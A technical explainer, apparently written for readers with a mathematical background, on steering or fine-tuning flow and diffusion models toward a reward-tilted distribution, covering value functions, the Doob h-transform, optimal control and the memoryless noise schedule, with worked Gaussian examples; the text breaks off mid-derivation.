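# Steering a flow or diffusion model by reward as it samples, or fine-tuning it for good: one target, two uses

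## How flow and diffusion models generate, and what a reward asks of them

Flow and diffusion models are neural networks that generate images, video, audio or molecular structures by turning random noise into a finished sample over many small steps. They are the dominant models for these tasks. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes to an MIT course, lists the image generators Nano Banana and FLUX, the video generator VEO-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold3 as examples. Developers train such a model to imitate a large collection of examples, but users often want something narrower, such as pictures that match a prompt closely or proteins that bind tightly to a given molecule. A reward function gives each finished sample $x$ a number $r(x)$ that measures how well it meets the user's goal.

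Reward alignment means raising the reward of a model's samples while keeping them close to what the pretrained model would produce. This can be done by steering, which changes the sampling procedure but not the network, or by fine-tuning, which trains the network further. Most recent work on either method aims at the same new distribution, and both methods reach it through the same correction to the model's dynamics.

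### From noise to data

An image is a long list of pixel values, so a sample is a vector $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Training begins by mixing a real example $x_1$ with Gaussian noise $x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the example. Much of the diffusion literature reverses the direction of time, and some models use other mixing coefficients, but neither changes the argument. We write $p_t$ for the distribution of $x_t$ over all possible pairs of noise and example.

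For one fixed pair, the state travels in a straight line at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. A sampler cannot use that velocity, because it does not yet have an $x_1$ to head for, and lines from many different pairs pass through the same point $x$ at time $t$. What it can use is their average,

$$b_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 - X_0 \mid X_t = x].$$

This average is the model's velocity. The average is enough because the density at a point changes only through the net flow of probability, which depends only on the mean velocity of the mass passing through. Holderrieth and Erives use the continuity equation, $\partial_t p_t = -\mathrm{div}(p_t b_t)$, to prove that a particle that starts as noise and follows $b_t$ has distribution $p_t$ at every later time.

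Learning $b_t$ is ordinary regression. Among all functions of $x$ and $t$, the conditional expectation is the one with the smallest mean squared error, so a network trained to predict $x_1 - x_0$ from $x_t$ converges on the velocity even though no single training target equals it. Each training step draws an example, some noise and a time, forms $x_t$, and takes a gradient step on

$$\left\| \hat b_t(x_t) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2 .$$

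Nobody has to simulate a trajectory during training, which keeps it cheap. Stable Diffusion 3 and Meta's Movie Gen Video both learned this way.

To generate a trajectory, the sampler draws $x_0$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and solves the ordinary differential equation $\dot x_t = b_t(x_t)$ up to $t=1$, in the simplest case with Euler steps $x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,b_t(x_t)$. Each Euler step takes one forward pass of the network, called a function evaluation. *WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sample usually requires tens to hundreds of evaluations. Below, "base model" means the pretrained network before any reward is used, and $p_1$ is its output distribution. The theory assumes that the network's velocity is exact.

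A one-dimensional example makes all of this computable by hand. Let the base distribution be $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the same as the noise. Then $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s_t^2 = (1-t)^2 + t^2$, which falls from 1 to 1/2 at the midpoint and climbs back to 1. The velocity is

$$b_t(x) = \frac{2t-1}{s_t^2}\,x,$$

so particles drift inward for the first half of the journey and outward for the second. The solution is $x_t = s_t x_0$. Every particle ends exactly where it began, and the starting noise determines the finished sample completely.

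### Adding noise to the sampler

Many samplers inject fresh randomness at every step. Left uncompensated, this would spread the distribution out too far. The compensation uses the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which the density of noisy states rises fastest relative to its size. The stochastic sampler is

$$dX_t = \Big[\, b_t(X_t) + \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2} \nabla \log p_t(X_t) \Big] dt + \sigma_t\, dW_t ,$$

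where $W_t$ is Brownian motion and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. In code, a step of length $h$ adds $h$ times the bracket plus $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$ times a standard Gaussian draw.

The added noise and the extra drift cancel in their effect on the density. The noise changes the density at the rate $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta p_t$, where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, and the extra drift changes it at the rate $-\mathrm{div}\big(p_t \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla \log p_t\big)$. Since $p_t \nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$, the second rate equals $-\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta p_t$, so the two sum to zero. The noise makes the paths jagged, but the distribution at each time remains $p_t$ for any choice of $\sigma_t \ge 0$, including one made after training. In practice, networks have errors and samplers take finite steps, so some noise levels give better samples than others. Holderrieth and Erives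 advise finding a good one by experiment.

The score needs no second network. Substituting $x_0 = (x_t - t x_1)/(1-t)$ into the definition of the velocity gives

$$b_t(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x] - x}{1-t}.$$

Given $x_1$, the noisy state is Gaussian with mean $t x_1$ and variance $(1-t)^2$. The score of that Gaussian is $(t x_1 - x)/(1-t)^2$, and averaging over the possible $x_1$ gives

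$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{t\,\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x] - x}{(1-t)^2}.$$

Both formulas contain a single unknown, the expected clean sample. Eliminating it leaves the conversion that *Multi-Bandwidth Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026) also derives for this interpolation:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{t\, b_t(x) - x}{1-t}, \qquad b_t(x) = \frac{x}{t} + \frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla \log p_t(x).$$

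In the Gaussian example, the first of these gives $-x/s_t^2$, the score of a Gaussian with variance $s_t^2$. Diffusion models usually learn the score, or equivalently the noise in $x_t$, while flow models learn the velocity. With Gaussian noise, each can be computed from the other. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) use this conversion in *Adjoint Matching* to write both families as one stochastic equation, and methods for one carry over to the other.

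### The endpoint posterior

Take a photograph so blurred and grainy that only a brown shape on a green ground remains. It could have come from a sharp picture of a dog on a lawn, or of a deer in a meadow, or of a great many other scenes, some far more likely than others. The endpoint posterior is the distribution over those sharp pictures. Formally, for a noisy state $x$ at time $t$, Bayes' rule gives

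$$p_{1|t}(x_1 \mid x) = \frac{p_t(x \mid x_1)\, p_1(x_1)}{p_t(x)} ,$$

which weighs each clean sample by how common it is under the base model and by how readily it would turn into $x$ once mixed with noise. At $t=0$ the state contains no information and the endpoint posterior is the whole of $p_1$. It narrows as $t$ approaches 1.

Its mean is the expected clean sample in the formulas above, called the denoiser in the literature. For images, this mean can be a blurry mix of dog and deer that need not resemble any picture the model would generate. The velocity depends only on the mean, but a reward depends on more, because the reward for the blurry mix can differ widely from the rewards for the sharp pictures averaged to make it.

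In the example, the endpoint posterior is Gaussian with mean $t x / s_t^2$ and variance $(1-t)^2/s_t^2$. A particle at $x=1$ halfway through therefore has endpoint posterior $\mathcal{N}(1, \tfrac12)$. The deterministic sampler, started from the same place, always arrives at $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. There is no contradiction here: the differential equation reproduces the distribution at each time, but it does not reproduce which noisy states go with which endpoints. A stochastic sampler can do both. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, show that with

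$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t}$$

the sampler, started from $x$ at time $t$, finishes with exactly the distribution $p_{1|t}(\cdot \mid x)$. This is the memoryless noise schedule, so named because the finished sample is then independent of the starting noise.

### The tilted distribution

Suppose a developer simply maximised the expected reward. The best distribution would put all its mass on the highest-scoring $x$, however unlike real data that $x$ might be. Since many reward functions are themselves neural networks, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note are open to adversarial examples, the winner could well be an image full of artefacts. The usual remedy is to charge for departure from the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_1) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p_1(x)]$, which is zero when $q = p_1$ and grows as $q$ puts mass where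 $p_1$ has little. The problem becomes

$$\max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_1),$$

with a strength $\lambda > 0$ that sets how much reward counts against closeness.

This has an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_1(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}, \qquad Z = \int p_1(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}\,dx ,$$

and suppose that $Z$ is finite. Multiplying the objective by $\lambda$ does not move its maximum, and

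$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_1(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{q(x)}\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*).$$

The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The unique maximiser is therefore $p^*$, the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues took it from the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences, where it has the same form. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write $\alpha$ for $1/\lambda$, and many papers absorb $\lambda$ into the reward.

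Tilting reweights what the base model already produces. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a sample's relative probability by $e^\lambda$. Mammadov and colleagues stress that two samples with equal reward keep the same relative frequencies as before. Any sample with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting.

For the running example, let the reward be $r(x) = -(x-2)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$, so that samples near 2 score best. The exponent of the tilted density is

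$$-\frac{x^2}{2} - (x-2)^2 = -\frac32 x^2 + 4x - 4 = -\frac32\Big(x - \frac43\Big)^2 - \frac43 .$$

The target is thus a Gaussian with mean $4/3$ and variance $1/3$. It is narrower than the base distribution, and its mean is two thirds of the way from the base mean to the best-scoring point. Its expected reward is $-7/9$, against $-5$ for the base model. Subtracting its KL divergence from the base, about 1.10, gives an objective of $-1.88$. Shifting the whole base distribution to $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ would give a lower objective of $-3$, with an expected reward of $-1$ and a KL divergence of 2.

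For other values of $\lambda$, the mean is $4\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$ and the variance is $1/(1+2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the mean moves only to 0.33. At $\lambda = 10$ it reaches 1.90, but the variance falls to 0.05, which removes almost all of the base model's diversity.

### What can serve as a reward

Conditioning on an outcome turns out to be a special case of tilting. Take a model of animal pictures and a classifier that gives the probability $p(c \mid x)$ that picture $x$ shows class $c$. Setting $r(x) = \log p(c\mid x)$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives

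$$p^*(x) \propto p_1(x)\,p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c),$$

where the last step is Bayes' rule. The tilted distribution is exactly the distribution of pictures of class $c$. The strength matters here: $\lambda = 2$ would weight each picture by $p(c\mid x)^2$, which is the right weight after two independent labellings that both came out as $c$, and so favours pictures whose class is obvious.

Inverse problems work the same way, with a measurement in place of the label. We observe $y = A(x) + n$, where $A$ is a known operation and $n$ is noise, and want to know which $x$ could have produced it. In inpainting, $A$ deletes part of an image and the task is to fill the hole plausibly. If $n$ is Gaussian with variance $\nu^2$, the log likelihood of the observation is $-\|y - A(x)\|^2 / (2\nu^2)$ plus a constant that is absorbed into $Z$. Using this as the reward with $\lambda = 1$ makes $p^*$ the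 Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior. Uehara and colleagues give a similar example from protein design called motif scaffolding, where the functional fragment is known and the model must generate a stable structure around it. The running example is also a small inverse problem. Its reward is the log likelihood of measuring 2 with noise of variance 1/2, and $\mathcal{N}(\tfrac43, \tfrac13)$ is the posterior for a standard normal prior.

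Human preference is different in kind. Nobody can write down a formula for how much people like an image, so developers collect comparisons and fit one. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe the standard procedure, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers image $x$ to image $x'$, for the same prompt, at

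$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x')}} ,$$

and a network $r$ is trained to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. PickScore and HPSv2 are widely used rewards of this learned kind. The comparisons fix only differences in $r$ between images for one prompt, which does no harm, since adding a constant to the reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. But $r$ is no longer the log probability of an event on which one could condition. Bayes' rule then gives no reason to prefer $\lambda = 1$, and the strength becomes a setting that the developer has to choose.

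### Two uses of one target

A developer can reach the target $p^*$ by steering or fine-tuning. Steering, which many papers call guidance or inference-time alignment, keeps the weights fixed and changes the sampler's steps so that its endpoints follow $p^*$. Fine-tuning changes the weights until ordinary sampling yields $p^*$. Potaptchik and colleagues point out that the ideal velocity is the same in both cases: the base velocity plus a multiple of the gradient of a value function, which rates a noisy state by the rewards of the endpoints it may lead to. A steering method estimates that gradient again at every step of every sample, while in fine-tuning a student network can learn the corrected velocity once. Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Diamond Maps* that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and has to start over for each new reward, whereas steering can use a new reward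 immediately but needs more compute for every sample and typically relies on inaccurate approximations.

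## The correction both routes need: the gradient of the value function

The reward is defined only for finished samples, but the sampler works with noisy, unfinished ones until the end of its run. The value function extends the reward to these noisy samples, and its gradient gives the correction to the model's dynamics.

### Rating an unfinished sample

For a noisy state $x$ at time $t$, the value function is

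$$V_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big],$$

where the average runs over the endpoint posterior. At $t=1$ the state is its own endpoint, so $V_1 = \lambda r$. At $t=0$ the average runs over all of $p_1$, so $V_0$ equals $\log Z$ everywhere. In between, the function changes gradually from flat to a copy of the scaled reward.

$V_t$ differs from the expected reward because it exponentiates the reward before averaging. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a state is equally likely to become a sample with reward 0 or one with reward 10. The expected reward is 5, but the value is $\log\frac{1 + e^{10}}{2} \approx 9.3$. A state can therefore have a high value even if most of the samples it could become have low rewards.

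When the reward is the log probability of a class, $r(x) = \log p(c \mid x)$ with $\lambda = 1$, the value function is $\log p(c \mid X_t = x)$, the log probability that the noisy picture will turn out to show class $c$. A classifier trained on noisy pictures estimates this quantity. Classifier guidance, an early steering method that Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, follows the gradient of this estimate.

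Conventions differ between papers. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues define the value function as a cost, which reverses its sign. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) uses $h_t = e^{V_t}$, the older notation from probability theory.

### From the value function to a new velocity

Imagine training a fresh flow model on samples from the tilted distribution $p^*$ instead of $p_1$. Its noisy states at time $t$ would have the density

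$$p^*_t(x) = \int p_t(x \mid x_1)\,p^*(x_1)\,dx_1 = \frac1Z \int p_t(x \mid x_1)\,p_1(x_1)\,e^{\lambda r(x_1)}\,dx_1 .$$

By Bayes' rule, $p_t(x \mid x_1)\,p_1(x_1) = p_t(x)\,p_{1|t}(x_1 \mid x)$. The factor $p_t(x)$ comes out of the integral, and what remains inside is the average that defines $e^{V_t(x)}$:

$$p^*_t(x) = \frac1Z\,p_t(x)\,e^{V_t(x)} .$$

So $e^{V_t(x)}$ is, up to a constant factor, the ratio of the noisy state $x$'s likelihood under the tilted distribution to its likelihood under the base one. Holderrieth and colleagues point out that this is why $V_t$ is defined as the log of an averaged exponential. The relation would not hold for any other average of future rewards.

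Taking logs and gradients gives the score of the imagined model,

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla V_t(x).$$

The imagined model starts from the same Gaussian noise and uses the same mixing as the base model, so the same conversion from score to velocity applies to both:

$$b^*_t(x) = \frac{x}{t} + \frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla \log p^*_t(x) = b_t(x) + \frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla V_t(x).$$

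Training on samples from $p^*$ would produce a velocity equal to the base velocity plus a known multiple of the value gradient. No such samples are available, but the formula does not require them.

That multiple, $(1-t)/t$, is half of $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$, the memoryless noise schedule. The literature therefore usually writes the corrected deterministic sampler as

$$\dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

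To get the stochastic version, add noise of size $\sigma_t$ and compensate with $\sigma_t^2/2$ times the new score. Write $a_t$ for the drift of the base model's stochastic sampler, which is the base velocity plus $\sigma_t^2/2$ times the base score. The corrected sampler is then

$$dX_t = \big[a_t(X_t) + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_t(X_t)\big]\,dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t .$$

The value gradient now has twice the weight, because the new velocity and the new score each contribute half. With another noise level $g_t$ in place of $\sigma_t$, the weight would be $(1-t)/t + g_t^2/2$.

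The correction also has a concrete meaning in terms of endpoints. The velocity at $x$ equals $(\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x] - x)/(1-t)$, so

$$b^*_t(x) - b_t(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}^*[X_1 \mid X_t = x] - \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x]}{1-t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ averages over the endpoint posterior after weighting each endpoint by $e^{\lambda r(x_1)}$. If a blurred photograph could show either a dog or a deer and the reward favours dogs, the base velocity heads for the average of all the candidate pictures, and the corrected velocity heads for an average in which the dogs count for more. No derivative of the reward appears here, so the correction exists even for a reward that has none.

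### The running example at the midpoint

Take the base distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and look at a particle at $x = 0$ when $t = \tfrac12$. Its base velocity is zero. For a general $x$ at this time the endpoint posterior is $\mathcal{N}(x, \tfrac12)$, which for the particle is $\mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac12)$. The average of $e^{-(X_1 - 2)^2}$ over $\mathcal{N}(x, \tfrac12)$ is a Gaussian integral, and its log is

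$$V_{1/2}(x) = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} - \frac12 \log 2 .$$

The gradient is $2 - x$, which is 2 at the particle's position. Since $\sigma_t^2/2 = 1$ at the midpoint, the correction raises the velocity from 0 to 2. The endpoint formula gives the same answer. Weighting $\mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac12)$ by the exponentiated reward produces $\mathcal{N}(1, \tfrac14)$, so the expected endpoint moves from 0 to 1. Dividing this shift by the remaining time of $\tfrac12$ gives 2.

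At other times the corrected velocity is

$$b^*_t(x) = \frac43 + \frac{4t-3}{3(1-t)^2 + t^2}\Big(x - \frac{4t}{3}\Big),$$

and a particle that starts at $x_0$ finishes at $\tfrac43 + x_0/\sqrt3$. Starting noise with variance 1 thus becomes the target $\mathcal{N}(\tfrac43, \tfrac13)$ exactly.

At $x=0$, the value gradient grows from 0 at $t=0$ to 4 at $t=1$, where it equals the slope of the reward. Its multiplier $(1-t)/t$ falls from infinity to zero. Their product stays finite, starting at $4/3$, peaking at 2 at the midpoint and falling to zero at $t=1$.

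### Doob's h-transform

An older derivation reaches the same stochastic sampler by reweighting whole sampling paths. Fine-tuning methods build on this derivation, which also shows where the choice of noise enters.

If we run the base model's stochastic sampler many times and keep each run with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$, the endpoints of the kept runs follow the tilted distribution. But at high $\lambda$ we discard almost every run. Doob's h-transform avoids this by changing the drift so that the sampler directly generates runs with the same distribution as the kept ones.

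The quantity $h_t(X_t) = e^{V_t(X_t)}$ is the best forecast, at time $t$, of the run's final weight. Because this forecast already uses all the information available at time $t$, it has no predictable trend, so $h_t(X_t)$ is a martingale. We can therefore weight each path up to time $t$ by $h_t(X_t)/h_0(X_0)$, which averages to 1.

Now consider one short step of length $\delta$ from $x$. The base sampler draws the next state $y$ from a Gaussian with mean $x + \delta a$ and variance $\delta \sigma_t^2$, where $a$ is the drift. The weights multiply the density of $y$ by $h_{t+\delta}(y)/h_t(x)$, which for a short step is nearly proportional to $e^{\nabla V_t(x)\cdot(y-x)}$. Completing the square gives

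$$-\frac{\|y - x - \delta a\|^2}{2\delta\sigma_t^2} + \nabla V_t\cdot(y-x) = -\frac{\|y - x - \delta (a + \sigma_t^2 \nabla V_t)\|^2}{2\delta\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}.$$

The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\delta\sigma_t^2\nabla V_t$. Reweighting the paths therefore has the same effect as adding $\sigma_t^2 \nabla V_t$ to the drift. Dandapanthula and Boffi make the argument in continuous time with Girsanov's theorem, the general result that equates reweighting random paths with changing their drift.

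The transform is named after the mathematician Joseph Doob, and Mammadov and colleagues cite his 1984 treatise on potential theory for it. Potaptchik and colleagues credit the resulting drift correction to work by Dai Pra from 1991.

### The same correction as optimal control

Stochastic optimal control deals with steering a random process at minimum cost, and it arrives at this drift as the solution of an optimisation problem. Let a control $u$ push the base sampler off course,

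$$dX_t = \big[a_t(X_t) + \sigma_t u_t(X_t)\big]\,dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t ,$$

and choose $u$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda r(X_1) - \frac12\int_0^1 \|u_t(X_t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

The squared control is a KL divergence. Over a step of length $\delta$, the controlled and base samplers draw from Gaussians with equal variance $\delta\sigma_t^2$ whose means differ by $\delta\sigma_t u$. Their KL divergence is $\|\delta\sigma_t u\|^2/(2\delta\sigma_t^2) = \tfrac{\delta}{2}\|u\|^2$. The sum over all steps is the KL divergence between the two path distributions, given the same starting noise. The developer is again trading reward against a KL penalty, as in the problem that defines the tilted distribution, but the penalty now applies to whole paths and not only to their endpoints.

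To solve the problem, let $V_t(x)$ stand for the best objective still achievable from state $x$ at time $t$. Over a short step, the best choice of $u$ must balance the gain in $V$ against the cost of control. This gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

$$\partial_t V_t + a_t\cdot\nabla V_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta V_t + \max_u\Big\{\sigma_t u\cdot\nabla V_t - \frac12\|u\|^2\Big\} = 0, \qquad V_1 = \lambda r .$$

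The maximum is at $u^* = \sigma_t\nabla V_t$ and contributes $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\|\nabla V_t\|^2$. This squared term makes the equation hard to solve directly, but the substitution $V_t = \log h_t$ removes it and leaves a linear equation,

$$\partial_t h_t + a_t\cdot\nabla h_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Delta h_t = 0, \qquad h_1 = e^{\lambda r}.$$

Its solution is the average of $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$ over runs of the uncontrolled sampler from $x$. The best achievable value of the objective is therefore the log of this average, and the optimal control adds $\sigma_t u^* = \sigma_t^2\nabla V_t$ to the drift, the same term as in the h-transform.

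This formulation helps fine-tuning in practice because it replaces sampling from an unknown distribution with an objective that a developer can estimate from simulated runs and improve by training a network.

### How the starting noise biases the answer

The control problem has a flaw that is easy to overlook. A control can change how a run continues but not where it begins, so the starting noise keeps its distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. For this reason the path weights are $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$ and not simply $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$. The optimally controlled sampler consequently produces endpoints with density

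$$p_1(x_1)\,e^{\lambda r(x_1)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V_0(X_0)} \mid X_1 = x_1\big],$$

where $V_0$ and the last average both refer to the sampler's own paths. If the starting noise partly determines the endpoint, some starting points promise more reward than others. Those have a high $V_0$, and the extra factor marks down the very endpoints they lead to. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. Language models escape it, because their fine-tuning has no starting noise on which the answer could depend.

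With a noiseless sampler, the starting noise determines the endpoint, so $V_0(X_0) = \lambda r(X_1)$. The extra factor that causes the bias is then $e^{-\lambda r(x_1)}$, which cancels the reward weighting, so fine-tuning returns the base distribution unchanged.

With some noise, the endpoint distribution lies between the base distribution and the target. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the Gaussian case in closed form. For the running example with a constant noise level, their formulas give the following endpoint distributions.

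| Noise level during control | Correlation of $X_0$ with $X_1$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.333 |
| memoryless schedule | 0 | 1.33 | 0.333 |

Too little noise leaves the mean short of $4/3$ and the variance too large. The same paper proves that the bias always has this direction for Gaussian targets with a quadratic reward. The bias shrinks quickly as noise increases, and at a constant noise level of 2 the endpoint distribution is almost indistinguishable from the target.

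One remedy is to tilt the starting noise as well, drawing it from a density proportional to $p_0(x_0)\,e^{V_0(x_0)}$, which cancels the denominator. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that Uehara and co-workers did this in 2024 by training a separate generative model for the noise. They object that this only moves the difficulty to another distribution, which needs its own model.

Another response is to give up the tilted distribution. Mammadov and colleagues keep the sampler noiseless and penalize departures from the base velocity directly, with $\dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + u_t(x_t)$ and the same squared cost. The control does not shrink with the noise, so fine-tuning has an effect. Each particle moves towards a better reward until the cost of moving further outweighs the gain. The resulting distribution differs from the tilted one, with a mean of 1.52 and a variance of only 0.06 in the running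 example.

### The memoryless schedule

If the finished sample is independent of the starting noise, $V_0$ is the same for every starting point, so the unwanted factor becomes a constant. The exact solution to the control problem is then the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this independence without a second model by fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule, which is $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$ for the linear interpolation.

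Running the sampler backwards from a finished sample makes the reason visible. The time-reversed process has the drift

$$-\frac{x}{t} - \Big(\frac{1-t}{t} - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\Big)\nabla\log p_t(x),$$

and the memoryless schedule makes the bracket zero. What remains is a process that shrinks the sample towards zero and adds Gaussian noise, at rates that do not depend on the data. Given $X_1$, its state at time $t$ has mean $tX_1$ and variance $(1-t)^2$, just like the mixtures used in training. At $t=0$ no trace of $X_1$ is left. This argument, which Dandapanthula and Boffi set out in full, also shows why the sampler's endpoint posterior agrees with that of the training mixtures.

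The memoryless schedule is infinite at $t=0$ and falls to zero at $t=1$, so the sample loses nearly all its dependence on the initial noise at the start. For diffusion models, this schedule is the continuous-time limit of DDPM, the sampler that Ho and colleagues published in 2020. Flow models and most later diffusion samplers typically add no noise during sampling, so developers have to switch to the memoryless schedule for fine-tuning.

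The memoryless schedule has infinite noise at $t=0$, which is hard to handle on a computer. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the schedule as numerically unstable near $t=0$ and say that practitioners use alternatives that are not memoryless. A small departure from the schedule at the start may change the result very little. In the running example, leaving out all noise before $t=0.05$ and using the memoryless schedule afterwards gives a mean of 1.332 instead of 1.333.

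#### What the theorem requires

Independence alone does not single out this schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t + \chi(t)$ also makes the endpoint independent of the starting noise if and only if, for every $t$ in $(0,1]$,

$$\lim_{t' \to 0}\; t'\exp\Big(-\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{\chi(s)}{2(1-s)^2}\,ds\Big) = 0 .$$

Every non-negative $\chi$ satisfies this, so a developer could add even more noise. The control problem would still yield the tilted distribution, as long as the fine-tuned model generates samples with the same noise.

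Their necessity theorem concerns a stronger requirement, that the fine-tuned model produce the tilted distribution under any noise schedule chosen afterwards, including none. It applies to flow and diffusion models that start from Gaussian noise, and to the control problem above, with a reward at the endpoint and no reward or cost on intermediate states. In that setting, fine-tuning must use exactly $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$. The theorem does not restrict methods that solve a different problem, such as regressing a student on the corrected velocity at noisy states made by mixing data with noise.

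The noise schedule determines whether the developer can remove the noise after fine-tuning without changing the output distribution. Under the memoryless schedule, the compensation term is $\tfrac{1-t}{t}\nabla\log p_t(x) = b_t(x) - x/t$, so the base sampler's total drift is $2b_t(x) - x/t$. The corrected sampler's drift has the same form, $2b^*_t(x) - x/t$. During fine-tuning, the developer puts the student's velocity $\hat b_t$ into this expression and simulates with noise. At the optimum, $\hat b_t$ equals $b^*_t$, which is the velocity of a flow model for the tilted distribution, so the developer can drop the noise and integrate $\dot x_t = \hat b_t(x_t)$. Under a different schedule, the intermediate distributions of the controlled process are not noised versions of its endpoint distribution. The conversion between velocity and score is valid only when they are, so removing the noise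 changes the output distribution.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the two choices on a text-to-image flow model, using as the reward ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. Without noise at sampling time, the base model scored −0.92 on average. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.45 with a constant noise level of 1 and to 0.78 with the memoryless schedule. When each model kept its training noise at sampling time, the constant-noise model scored 0.01 and the memoryless model 0.88. Without sampling noise, the constant-noise model also generated more varied images, with a diversity score of 43.1 against 37.2 for the memoryless model. The initial-noise bias predicts both the lower reward and the greater variety. However, the comparison covers only one alternative schedule, and finite step sizes may account for part of the gap.

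### One drift for steering and fine-tuning

According to Potaptchik and colleagues, steering and fine-tuning share the drift $b^*_t = b_t + \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla V_t$. The pretrained network gives $b_t$, so the value gradient $\nabla V_t$ is the only unknown in both cases.

The identity assumes a perfect base model, one whose velocity equals the conditional expectation $b_t$, so that its output distribution is $p_1$ and the conversion gives the true score. If the velocity is slightly wrong, the deterministic and stochastic samplers produce different base distributions, and a correction derived for one is not exact for the other.

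It also assumes continuous time. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured how far their base model departs from this assumption by sampling it with and without the memoryless noise. With 10 steps, the average ImageReward was −2.28 with noise and −1.39 without. With 40 steps, the number they used for fine-tuning, it was −1.38 with noise and −0.92 without. The two averages agreed only at 100 steps, where both were −0.88.

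The identity holds only with the exact value function. An error in $\nabla V_t$ enters the velocity multiplied by $(1-t)/t$, which is 9 at $t = 0.1$ and $1/9$ at $t = 0.9$. An error of a given size therefore distorts the velocity most early in the run, when the endpoint posterior is still broad and averaging rewards over it is hardest.

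## Estimating the value gradient

The value function averages the exponentiated reward over the endpoint posterior, but the pretrained network gives only the mean of that posterior. Some estimators therefore replace the posterior with a single point, some draw samples from it, and some train a separate network to output the value directly.

### Formulas with and without the reward's gradient

Suppose that $N$ independent endpoints $x_1^{(1)}, \dots, x_1^{(N)}$ from the endpoint posterior of a state $x$ are available. Give each one a weight that grows with its reward,

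$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x_1^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r(x_1^{(j)})}} .$$

Potaptchik and colleagues give two formulas that turn these endpoints into an estimate of the value gradient. The gradient-free formula uses the fact that the correction to the velocity equals the shift in the expected endpoint divided by the remaining time:

$$\frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla V_t(x) \approx \frac{1}{1-t}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, x_1^{(i)} - \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_t = x]\Big).$$

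The reward is used only to compute the weights, so it doesn't need to be differentiable and can be a physics simulation or any other program. The network supplies the expected endpoint.

The gradient-based formula needs a differentiable reward and a differentiable way of making endpoints, $x_1 = \Phi(\varepsilon; t, x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise whose distribution does not depend on $x$. Holding the noise fixed and differentiating the log of the average gives

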